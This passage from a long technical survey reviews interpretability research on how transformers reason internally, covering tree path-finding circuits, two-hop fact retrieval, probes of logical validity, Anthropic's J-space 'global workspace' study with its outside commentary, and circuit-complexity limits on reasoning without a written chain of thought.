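|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 41.2 | 50.4 | 75.1 |
| Next bit of the first number | 0.0 | 92.7 | 6.4 |

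Removing the carry seriously hurt performance at every size. Removing the queue in graph search lowered the score by 43.6 points, and removing the carry in multiplication lowered it by 20.3. Removing the next bit of the first number had a much less consistent effect, perhaps because attention can retrieve that bit again from the question.

These ablations show that a network that can do the task uses the feature. A network still on the plateau has almost no accuracy to lose, so the ablations cannot show that the finished network relies on the early version of the feature. There is some reason to doubt that it does, since many quiet features became harder to read again after the loss fell. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the networks may have switched to a different representation.

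A model can therefore change gradually for a long time before its answers suddenly improve, and it may still be learning while its loss is flat. But researchers had to know what to look for to detect that change, which is possible when the task has a textbook algorithm. There is less evidence for language models. Nikankin and colleagues followed the arithmetic units of Pythia-6.9B through training and found that the units accumulated steadily, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. The first version the team examined, at step 23,000 of 143,000, could already do arithmetic well, so it is still unknown whether the rules had built up before the ability appeared.

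## Several reasoning steps within one forward pass

Some questions have a serial depth of two or more. For example, to name the wife of the man who recorded a song, one first has to know who recorded it. A model that answers such a question without a chain of thought must either use a shortcut or compute the intermediate result in its activations during a single forward pass. The clearest evidence that a transformer can compute intermediate results this way comes from a small network that finds paths in trees.

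### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a transformer to find paths through trees. It had six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million weights. Each tree had 16 points, or nodes, branching out from a single root, with at most two branches at each node. The input listed the links between parent and child nodes in shuffled order, then a goal at the end of one branch, then the root. The network had to write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

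The difficulty is in choosing the right branch at each fork. Take a smaller tree with the links 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5, 3→6 and 6→7, where the goal is 7. A search that starts at 1 may have to explore both branches. It is easier to start at 7 and work backward, because every node has only one parent. The network does this one layer at a time:

1. The first layer copies each parent's label to its child's position, so the position of 7 in the link 6→7 now holds both ends of the link. It also copies the goal to the last position in the input, where the network will predict the next node.
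2. At the last position, the second layer's attention head finds the link that ends in 7 and copies its parent, 6.
3. The third layer's head finds the link that ends in 6 and copies 3.
4. The fourth layer's head copies 1, which is where the path starts. The last position now holds the chain 1→3→6→7, so the network writes 3.

It then runs again from 3. Since the first layer only prepares the links, the other five can climb at most five levels.

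Probes recovered both ends of a link perfectly from the child's position after the first layer. A causal test gives better evidence. If the third layer's head only supplies the goal's grandparent, replacing its output with its output on a different tree should not hurt performance, provided the goal has the same grandparent in both trees. Brinkmann and colleagues made the equivalent swap for the head in each layer, and the network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five steps.

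For longer paths, the network also climbs from several other nodes at the same time, using spare positions, such as commas, whose original content it no longer needs. Suppose a six-step path runs straight from 1 to 7. By the fourth layer, the last position has climbed from 7 to 4. If a spare position started at 4, it has climbed to 1 by then, and joining the two pieces gives the whole path. The researchers could read these partial paths from the spare positions with probes. When they replaced the activations there with those from other trees, predictions did not change for paths of up to four steps, barely changed for five, and changed substantially for longer ones. The network therefore uses the stored results when its main method runs out of layers.

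The network also has a fallback rule, in which the last two layers raise the scores of the current node's children, except dead ends. When the goal is far away, this rule never excludes the right child, but it cannot choose between two children that both lead further. In a 16-node tree, a six-step path leaves only nine nodes for side branches, so many of those branches are short and the rule often works. The rule would be less reliable in larger trees. The overall accuracy of 99.7% does not show how accurate the network is on the longest paths.

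For paths of up to five steps, the network uses an algorithm, backward chaining, and for longer paths it combines this with a heuristic. Backward chaining produces intermediate results that later steps use, but some problems need more of them than the network produces. Theorems about transformer depth would lead one to expect this kind of limit. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only inputs that listed the links from the leaves up to the root, and they do not claim that language models use the same method.

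### Facts that arrive too late

Language models face a similar problem when they have to combine two facts from memory. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The first step, or hop, leads to John Lennon (the "bridge entity"), and the second to Yoko Ono. They tested six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion weights. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped questions that a model still answered correctly without the song's title or without the word "performer".

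To see what an activation contained, the researchers copied it into a different prompt that asked the model to describe whatever was in that slot. If the model described John Lennon, they counted the bridge entity as present. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at the end of "Imagine" around layer 8 on average, and the final answer first appeared at the end of the question around layer 17. All six models showed this order. Three tests, including one that blocked attention between the two positions, showed that relevant information moved from the first position to the second, mostly in the middle layers.

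The method could make the bridge entity appear too early, because the copied activation passes through more layers, which might finish an incomplete lookup. It also found the bridge entity in only 46% to 75% of the questions that models answered correctly. It may have missed the entity in the other questions, or the models may have answered some of them in a different way.

The order of the two steps may explain why a model can retrieve both facts separately but fail to combine them. Information moves only forward through the layers, so if the model identifies Lennon only after the layers that can retrieve his wife, it cannot go back and use them. To test this, the researchers took questions that a model got wrong even though it could retrieve each fact separately. They copied an activation from a later layer to an earlier one at the same position and resumed the computation from there, so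 that the earlier layers could use it. This corrected 32% to 66% of the errors, depending on the model and the position.

These figures probably overstate how many errors are due to lateness. The researchers counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs. Also, when the models failed, the bridge entity at the end of the first hop appeared later on average in only four of them, and slightly earlier in the other two.

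### Learning to combine facts

In a more controlled test, Boshi Wang and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on invented facts. The networks learned to combine facts, but only through grokking, after very long training. They could then chain two facts that had each appeared in other two-step examples, but not two that they had only learned separately. They could, however, compare separately learned facts, such as two people's ages. Comparing two facts does not require using one to find the other, so the network can look up both in the same layers.

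In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of data to find out which of the two facts causes the difficulty. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the individual facts but included only some of them in two-step examples, then tested it on new combinations.

| First fact appeared in two-step examples | Second fact appeared in two-step examples | Result on new combinations |
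|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training |
| No | Yes | Improved later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance throughout |
| No | No | Near chance throughout |

Success or failure depended only on the second fact. The researchers found that the network has identified the bridge entity by layer 5. They replaced its activation there with one for the same entity from an unrelated fact, and checked whether the network still gave the right final answer. The swap began to work at about the point in training when the network began to generalise, so the network had come to represent an entity in the same way however it reached it. Injecting noise instead reduced performance, which confirms that the activation matters.

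The second step fails because the network has learned the second fact in its lower layers. When it learns a fact in isolation, those layers can look it up entirely from the input words, and the upper layers only have to convert the result into an output. For single facts, a linear map could reproduce almost everything that happened after layer 5. In a two-step question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact themselves, starting from an activation instead of a word, and they have learned to do this only for facts that appeared in two-step examples.

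Two experiments support this explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers on individual facts in the form of activations, with no two-step examples, and performance on the failing combinations improved substantially. They also built a version in which the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so the network can use the same lookup twice. This version generalised to all four kinds of combination.

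*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) similarly proposes that language models learn to represent the bridge entity as an answer to write, which may be the wrong form for starting another lookup. This would explain why models can often combine the facts once they write out the bridge entity's name. The next forward pass can then process the name like any other word, starting from the first layer.

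Despite these failures, language models sometimes seem to take two steps internally. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* reports that Anthropic changed Claude's answer to a question about the number of legs from 8 to 6 by replacing its internal representation of "spider" with "ant".

### Attention heads that choose the next deduction

When a model writes out a chain of thought, each forward pass determines what comes next. *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) looks for the attention heads responsible for this in four models with about 4 to 14 billion weights. The models received facts such as A and F and rules such as "if A, then D", and had to follow worked examples to write a series of deductions in a fixed symbolic format.

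The models were confident about most tokens but gave a probability below 0.8 to many of the tokens that selected a fact or a rule, or determined whether to add another fact. This uncertainty was not always about the logic, because several deductions were often valid and only the order used in the worked examples determined which should come first.

To find the heads involved, the researchers made pairs of prompts that differed in one relevant fact, rule or set of worked examples, then patched the output of individual heads from one prompt into the other. Heads that read the facts and rules were mostly in earlier layers than heads that made the choices. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, restoring a single head's output raised the probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points.

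Ablating the identified heads, about 3% of the total, reduced the accuracy of individual deductions almost to zero in all four models. Ablating a random 3% did much less damage. On two established logic tests, Phi-4's accuracy fell to 44.6% on the one with two possible answers and 29.2% on the one with three, both slightly below chance. The models still wrote in the right format, but their deductions were wrong.

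These heads are necessary for the task, but they may not be specific to deduction. Removing all of them also hurt performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, much more than removing random heads did. Some of them may just retrieve information from the prompt, which many tasks require. The model also spreads a whole proof over multiple passes, writing out the result of each deduction for use in the next pass.

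### Reusable operations

Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Primitives and Compositional Geometry of Reasoning in Language Models*, asked whether models use the same basic operations, which they call algorithmic primitives, in different problems. In the travelling salesperson problem, where the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, a common rule of thumb is to go to the nearest unvisited city. Finding that city is one example of a primitive.

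The researchers recorded activations from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, as it wrote out its reasoning on route-finding, logic and competition mathematics problems. They sorted the activations into 50 clusters by similarity and read the text that went with each cluster. One cluster matched text about finding the nearest city, and another matched checks and corrections. The activations moved between clusters in regular patterns, such as repeated cycles of generating a route and computing its length.

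These clusters could reflect the text's topic rather than an operation inside the model, since passages about distances should produce similar activations whatever computation lies behind them. Lippl and colleagues therefore derived a steering vector from each cluster and added it to the model's activations. The vectors increased the matching behaviour in the model's writing, and some also affected a different kind of problem from the one used to derive them. As with other steering results, the model may not rely on these directions without intervention. The experiment also does not show how the model carries out an operation once it has begun.

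### Valid conclusions and wrong answers

A model can also contain the result of a logical judgement without giving the right answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion weights) 1,200 sets of premises, each with a proposed conclusion. Half the conclusions followed from the premises, and the rest had one change that made them invalid. The model had to answer YES or NO, and it answered YES every time.

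A linear probe on the model's activations nevertheless separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, on argument structures absent from the probe's training data. Its AUROC was still 0.897 when the invalid conclusions used essentially the same words as the valid ones, so it was not just detecting words like "not".

Most of this information had reached the model's output. The YES logit minus the NO logit was usually larger for valid conclusions, and this difference alone separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. But the difference was always positive, so the model always answered YES. When the researchers moved the cutoff from zero to about 2.9, accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt instead raised it to 81.4%, mainly because the examples shifted the logits, which had a similar effect to moving the cutoff. Letting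 the model reason in writing raised accuracy to 90.2%, higher than any cutoff could achieve.

Larger models in the same family had much less of this problem:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC from the YES and NO logits | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC from the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model had lower accuracy than the 4B model because 113 of its responses contained neither YES nor NO. When the researchers restricted the 8B model to those two words, it was right 94.3% of the time.

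Validity is therefore decodable in the smallest model, where it affects the logits but never changes the answer. Villuri and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so their results do not show whether the logits depend on the direction the probe uses. Other models do appear to use such a direction. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that steering along a validity direction changes models' judgements of whether an argument is valid. It also finds that models tend to confuse valid arguments with believable ones, and that this happens less when they reason in writing.

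The same confusion affects the probe. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, leaving no way to tell whether the conclusion followed, a probe still scored 0.817. Much of its success must therefore come from how plausible the conclusions sound. But for invalid conclusions that swapped who did what to whom, removing the premises lowered the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592, so the model compares at least some conclusions with their premises.

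Probes for types of reasoning can be even more misleading. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe perfectly distinguished problems that called for deduction, generalising from examples or finding the best explanation. However, the problems' different formats explained all of its success, and causal tests found no link between the pattern it detected and how the model reasoned.

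To rule out plausibility as an explanation, Villuri and colleagues also described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the 0.6B model whether the ant ended at a given position. The wrong positions were the right answers to other questions, so no position looked more plausible than another. The model again always answered YES. For paths of two or three moves, a probe had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.587 for the logits. For four to six moves, these fell to 0.581 and 0.538, so there was almost no sign that the model had worked out the answer. The network's depth is not necessarily the reason, since the final position is the sum of the moves, which a transformer could in principle add in parallel.

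## A small set of representations that multi-step reasoning depends on

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used a method that turns any activation into a ranked list of words. Unlike a probe, it needs no target chosen in advance. Working at Anthropic, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, they isolated a small part of the model's activations. Altering this part redirects multi-step inferences, and suppressing it almost eliminates them, though the model still writes fluent text. This is the most direct evidence yet that a language model's automatic processing is separate from its internal step-by-step inference, although tasks do not divide between the two as neatly as the paper's theory suggests.

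### The Jacobian lens

An older method, the logit lens, multiplies an intermediate activation by the output matrix $W_U$, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works well near the end of the network, but in earlier layers it mostly gives meaningless fragments because the model stores information there in a different form.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this by estimating what the remaining layers do to an activation on average. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which records how much each coordinate of one vector changes when each coordinate of another changes slightly. For each layer $\ell$, Gurnee and colleagues average these slopes over many texts and pairs of positions:

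$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{\partial\, h_L^{(s)}}{\partial\, h_\ell^{(t)}}\right) \quad \text{over all texts and all } s \geq t$$

Here $h_\ell^{(t)}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and $h_L^{(s)}$ is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. The average covers 1,000 passages of ordinary text. The word list for an activation is then

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

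If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, this reduces to the logit lens.

The averaging matters because an activation has different effects in different texts. An activation for "spider" might make "8" more likely in a question about legs and "web" more likely in a story. Averaging shrinks these context-dependent effects and leaves a general tendency to make the model say "spider" at some point. The list therefore shows words that the model is disposed to say, whether or not it is about to say them.

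On a prompt that required the colour of Mars, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. With the logit lens, "Mars" and "red" appeared only in the upper layers. The tuned lens, which uses linear maps trained to predict the model's final output, ranked "red" first from early layers onward, making the intermediate step hard to see. On two-hop questions, ablating the J-lens direction for the intermediate result changed the model's output about twice as much as ablating the direction from either of the other lenses.

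### Defining the J-space

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction $v_i$ for one token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than coordinates in the residual stream, so combinations of these directions can reproduce any activation at all. To pick out something narrower, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few directions at a time. The J-space at a given layer contains every vector of the form

$$\sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \geq 0, \qquad |S| \leq k$$

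where $S$ is a set of tokens and $k$ is usually no more than 25. An activation's J-space component is the closest vector of this form that their search procedure can find. Despite its name, the J-space isn't a subspace, because adding two combinations of 25 directions can give one that needs 50.

The boundary therefore depends on $k$, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Different experiments use 10, 16 or 25. They arrived at 25 by adding directions until each new one improved the approximation no more than a random direction would. With $k = 25$, the J-space component never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained.

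The J-space's contents are also meaningful only in some layers. On a scale where the first layer is 0 and the last is 100, the word lists are mostly noise before 38. From 38 to about 92, they contain words for abstract concepts that often persist over several tokens. After that, they become predictions of the next token.

The early noise could be a failure of the lens, so the researchers also ran a test that did not use it. They replaced a country's embedding in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of two countries' embeddings, and varied the proportions. In early layers the activation shifted gradually with the blend, but from about layer 38 it switched sharply from one country to the other. The network does change at that depth, but earlier layers could still contain reportable information that the lens misses.

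### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses the concepts on these lists, the researchers exchange one for another. They put the J-lens vectors for the two concepts side by side in a matrix $V$ and calculate

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad \tilde h = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, so $c$ contains the amount of each concept in the activation, and $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. The rest of the activation stays the same. The earlier replacement of "spider" with "ant", which changed an answer from 8 to 6, was one of these swaps. The prompt, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", does not contain the word "spider", but the word appears in the J-lens lists.

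They repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, counting a swap as successful if the answer it implied became the model's most likely output. The swap succeeded on 70% of the questions in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

A successful swap doesn't prove that the model took two steps, since the direction for "spider" might already include part of the direction for "8". Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition and now heads a team at Google DeepMind, considers a related possibility in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general "Frenchness" with the request for a capital, and reach Paris without first identifying France.

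On either account, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer should work at similar depths. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. Nanda finds this convincing. But when he replicated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, the two kinds of swap were about equally effective on some prompts, so some apparent two-step answers could be shortcuts.

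Arithmetic gives clearer evidence of separate steps. On "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively deeper layers of Opus 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70 (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 made it favour 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The answers differed because different operations remained after each step. Replacing 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, with only its result appearing there.

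The researchers also tested whether the rest of the activation could redirect answers equally well. For 90 two-hop prompts, they built a direction for each intermediate concept by averaging activations, without using the J-lens, and split it into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component typically held 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when the researchers also held the original concept's J-space values fixed, which suggests that the remainder works mainly by changing the J-space in later layers. But holding those values fixed also keeps the original concept active, so the 6% result shows that the remainder rarely overrides a conflicting J-space signal, but not what it could do alone.

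### One concept in several tasks

If many parts of the network use the same representation, replacing it should change the answers to several different questions. The researchers asked the model separately for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and each time replaced the representation of "France" with that of "China" in the same way. The model answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan.

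This is one of the most successful examples. The full test covered four kinds of concept with four questions about each:

| Concepts swapped | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |
| All | 76 of 192 |

Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101. Swaps failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space beforehand. This is some evidence that the successful swaps act on a signal the model normally uses, since an artificial effect would be less likely to depend on how strongly the concept was already present. The swaps of number words may have failed because the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or because its representation of them doesn't line up with the directions for single tokens.

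### The same information with and without the J-space

The strongest evidence for a split between automatic processing and flexible inference comes from tasks that all depend on the same fact. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. They found the same pattern across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens lists about equally often in every task, so its presence there did not show whether the model was using it.

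A second experiment used text with lines of a fixed width. To break lines in the right place, the model must track how many characters each line contains. When it only continued the text, no numbers appeared in the J-lens lists, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't affect the line breaks. When it was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. Numbers also appeared when it was asked for the first letter of the count, and the swap changed that answer from F to S. The model evidently has the count in all three tasks but brings it into the J-space only when it needs the count to answer a question.

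The J-space can also help the model avoid a word. In one example, the model was given a sentence mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either the country described or a different one. After the direction for "France" was ablated in layers 38 to 54, the model could still name France when asked to, but it was about five times as likely to say France when it was supposed to name a different country. Suppressing another country's direction by the same amount had a much smaller effect. Ablating the "France" direction in layers 75 to 92 instead made the model less likely to say France. Across 63 such items, the model needed the early representation to rule the word out and the late one to say it.

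### Suppressing the J-space

To find out what the model can do without these representations, the researchers suppressed the strongest ones throughout a text. At each token position, over a band of layers, they removed the activation's component along each of the ten most active J-lens directions. They left a direction alone if its token was among the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, so that they would not just delete the word the model was about to write. Light, medium and heavy versions of this intervention covered different ranges of layers.

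On two-hop questions, Sonnet 4.5 normally gets nearly everything right, and heavy suppression reduced its accuracy almost to zero. The researchers also ran a wider set of tasks, comparing the results with the intact model and with an intact Haiku 4.5:

| Near the intact model's score, even under heavy suppression | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | Two-hop questions |
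| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Copying an answer from a passage (SQuAD) | General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) |
| Classifying sentiment | Decoding a Caesar cipher |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | Translation |
| | Summarising |
| | Writing sonnets |

Suppressing the J-space also impaired ordinary text prediction much less than two-hop reasoning. The predictions that changed tended to depend on something the model had inferred about the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The model's continuations were still plausible, but more generic.

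These results fit the idea that the J-space supports flexible inference, but the table doesn't show a clean split between reasoning and automatic processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, yet scores on TriviaQA fell sharply. Some TriviaQA questions may need several steps, but exam questions can also require reasoning, and scores on those didn't fall sharply.

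The form of the answer may explain part of the pattern. The tasks the model could still do involve choosing from a few options or copying words from the passage, while the ones it failed require it to produce its own words. J-lens directions are by definition the ones that make the model more likely to say particular words. Sparing the most likely next tokens protects only the next word, so suppression could still disrupt an answer the model is preparing several words ahead. The failed tasks may also be more fragile under any large disturbance, which the comparison with Haiku can't rule out. The Spanish experiment avoids these problems better because the swap left the model able to write and changed only some uses of the same fact.

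On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, suppression did much less damage when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this to mean that the written steps served a function that the J-space would otherwise have to serve. If so, the J-space and a chain of thought are partly interchangeable as places to keep intermediate results.

### Before and after training as an assistant

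The J-space already exists in the base model, so learning to predict text is enough to produce it. Post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, mainly changes whose perspective its contents reflect.

In one example, a user mentions having taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says that the pain has gone. During the user's message, the post-trained model's J-space contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING", while the base model's contained "pain", "now" and "feels". In small sets of prompts about danger and bereavement, the assistant's reaction usually appeared in the base model's J-space only when the assistant's turn began.

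The two models also differed when the researchers told them not to think about something while copying a sentence. The forbidden concept entered the J-space in both, but words beginning with "fail" also appeared on 93% of trials in the post-trained model, compared with 17% in the base model. This could be self-monitoring, but the words might be a response to the instruction itself. The researchers did not show that failing to suppress the concept caused them.

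### How far the workspace comparison goes

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, part of a theory of how the human brain makes information available for deliberate use. In this theory, many specialised systems work in parallel, and information becomes accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that they can all read from. "Accessible" here means available for report, reasoning and control of action, whether or not any experience accompanies it.

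The model's weights provide some support for the comparison. Feedforward blocks in the workspace layers amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Some attention heads also specialise in carrying J-space contents between positions. When the researchers added a concept to the model's activations and asked the model what it noticed, it named the concept on 54% of trials. Disabling the top 1% of these heads reduced this rate to 9%, while disabling the same number of random heads did not reduce it.

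Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and two colleagues, also writing in the external commentary, accept that some representations have a privileged role but doubt that the evidence yet shows a single workspace. The J-lens selects directions for their influence on later output, so it isn't surprising that they are influential. These directions could still affect the network through separate mechanisms, such as one for arithmetic and another for creative writing. A shared process that controls what enters the workspace would be evidence of a common system, but Gurnee and colleagues have not identified one.

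*Anthropic's global workvibes theory* reports stronger objections from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. He argues that Gurnee and colleagues drop most of the theory's requirements and keep only those that naturally come with being able to report something. He also points out that the simpler logit lens reveals much of the same structure, which they acknowledge. This weakens the case for the Jacobian as a special discovery, but it also means the structure isn't just a product of one method.

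The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, are more favourable. In the same commentary, they call the result a landmark but ask whether information enters the J-space all at once, as it does in the brain's workspace. The experiment with blended countries, which Anthropic's researchers added after Dehaene and Naccache's first draft, suggests that it does. The two neuroscientists also thought 25 active concepts was high, because most estimates for human working memory are three or four. But the 25 directions often correspond to aspects of one idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six words were present at once across the workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer.

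The lens misses a good deal. It has one direction per token, so it can show "blackmail" only as the fragment "black". To address this, the researchers built directions for about 12,700 whole words from the model's average activations just before it would output each one. When they asked the model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and used these directions to swap "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven", the answer changed from Russian to German. The same swap did not work with the J-lens directions for fragments of the two names. The word lists also don't show how concepts relate to one another. For example, a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has the legs.

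Work on open models makes it less likely that the J-space is unique to Claude. Nanda reports that the core claims held up on Qwen 3.6 27B, though he doubts that all the finer details will generalise between models. Anthropic has released its code, and *J-Space*, an independent explainer, reproduces a small example on another open model. It is not yet clear how small a model can be and still have this structure, or when the structure first appears during training.

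The most important difference for reasoning is that the brain's workspace is recurrent. Dehaene and Naccache note that its contents can circulate through the same circuits for as long as a problem requires. A forward pass has no such loop. Even computing (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 takes up much of the network's depth, with 21 emerging around layer 71, 42 around layer 79 and 49 only in the final layers. To continue beyond the last layer, the model has to generate text and process it as input.

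## Problems that require a written chain of thought

A longer input gives a transformer more positions to process in parallel but no more layers, so the limit on how many steps that depend on one another it can perform in one pass stays the same however long the problem is. For instance, the path-finding network's main method could climb at most five levels of a tree.

By the end of a 100-token chain of thought, a 60-layer model may have run through 6,000 layers in sequence. The model can also use activations from earlier passes, but each layer's attention reads only what the layer below it produced, so a result at the top of the network can return to the bottom only as a written token.

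Theorists have used this to prove limits on what a model can do without a chain of thought. Their proofs are about inputs that grow without bound, so applying them to real models and problems of ordinary length requires some care.

### Following a list of shuffles

Suppose five objects stand in a row, ABCDE. "Swap" exchanges the first object with the second and the third with the fourth. "Shift" moves the last object to the front. To follow the list swap, shift, swap, shift, a model can write down the new order after every instruction:

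1. Swap: BADCE
2. Shift: EBADC
3. Swap: BEDAC
4. Shift: CBEDA

A single pass can produce each line, however long the list is, because each line depends only on the line before and one instruction. Each instruction is a permutation, and each line records the product so far. Swap and shift together can produce 60 of the 120 possible orders, and the 60 corresponding permutations form a group called A5. The "word problem" of A5 is to find the product of a list of its members.

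The order of the instructions matters. Swap, swap, shift, shift gives DEABC, so a model can't find the answer by counting how often each instruction appears. Counting would be enough if each instruction turned a dial by a fixed number of places, because only the total would matter.

A network could work faster than writing one line per instruction. It could combine the first instruction with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, all at the same time, then keep combining the results in pairs. Eight instructions take three rounds and 1,024 take ten. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, and the network has a fixed number of layers. Nobody has found a practical method that needs only a fixed number of rounds.

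### What one pass can compute

Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, networks of simple gates that operate on 0s and 1s. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. In the three classes of circuit that matter here, the number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length $n$, such as $n^3$, because a circuit of unlimited size could store the answer to every possible input.

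| Class | Gates | Depth | Examples of what it can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs to a gate | Fixed | Adding two numbers |
| TC0 | The same gates, plus majority | Fixed | Counting, sorting, multiplication |
| NC1 | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs to a gate | Grows like $\log n$ | The product of a list of permutations |

A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count in a single step. TC0 can compute everything AC0 can, and also parity (whether the number of 1s is odd), which AC0 provably cannot. NC1 can compute everything TC0 can. Most researchers believe it can compute more, but nobody has proved it. In 1989 David Barrington showed that the A5 word problem is as hard as anything in NC1, so a TC0 circuit family that solved it could be used to solve every other problem in NC1.

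William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that TC0 circuits can compute anything a transformer can compute in one forward pass over $n$ tokens, if the transformer stores numbers in about $\log n$ bits. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that the weaker AC0 circuits are enough if the number of bits is fixed. The results differ because $\log n$ bits let a transformer average over $n$ positions accurately enough to count them, which a fixed number of bits doesn't allow once $n$ is large enough.

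Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer that writes a chain of thought of $T$ tokens can imitate any circuit with $T$ gates, in effect by writing the output of one gate at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that with a chain whose length grows as a power of $n$, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Both proofs establish what some suitable transformer could do, which may differ from what a particular trained model does.

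### The ceiling of a task

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, start instead from a model that already exists and ask how well it can do without the content of its chain. They call a circuit shallow if its depth is fixed, and define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on random inputs:

$$\text{shallow}_n(d,s)=\max_{C}\ \Pr\big[C(x)=y(x)\big]$$

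Here $x$ is a random input of length $n$, $y(x)$ is the right answer, and $C$ can be any TC0-style circuit, including one that uses random bits, with depth at most $d$ and at most $n^s$ gates. The proofs start from the fact that running a transformer a fixed number of times is also a shallow computation, because each pass has a fixed depth and so the total depth is fixed too.

He and colleagues distinguish three degrees of seriality:

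- A task is inherently serial if no family of shallow circuits gets every input right. This is a weak condition, since shallow circuits might still get nearly all of them right.
- A task is average-case serial if the ceiling stays below 100% by some fixed margin on long inputs. An example is the product of arbitrary permutations of five objects. Counting the odd permutations in the list shows whether the product is odd or even, which leaves 60 possibilities out of 120, but a shallow circuit has to guess among those.
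- A task is maximally serial if a shallow circuit can do no better on long inputs than guess. The word problem of A5 is the main example, where guessing is right one time in 60.

Their first theorem, necessity, is that accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling when someone replaces a finished chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as a row of dots or a restatement of the question. The proof is that producing the replacement is a shallow step and answering from it takes one more pass, so together they are a shallow computation. On a maximally serial task, all accuracy above chance must therefore come from the chain's content.

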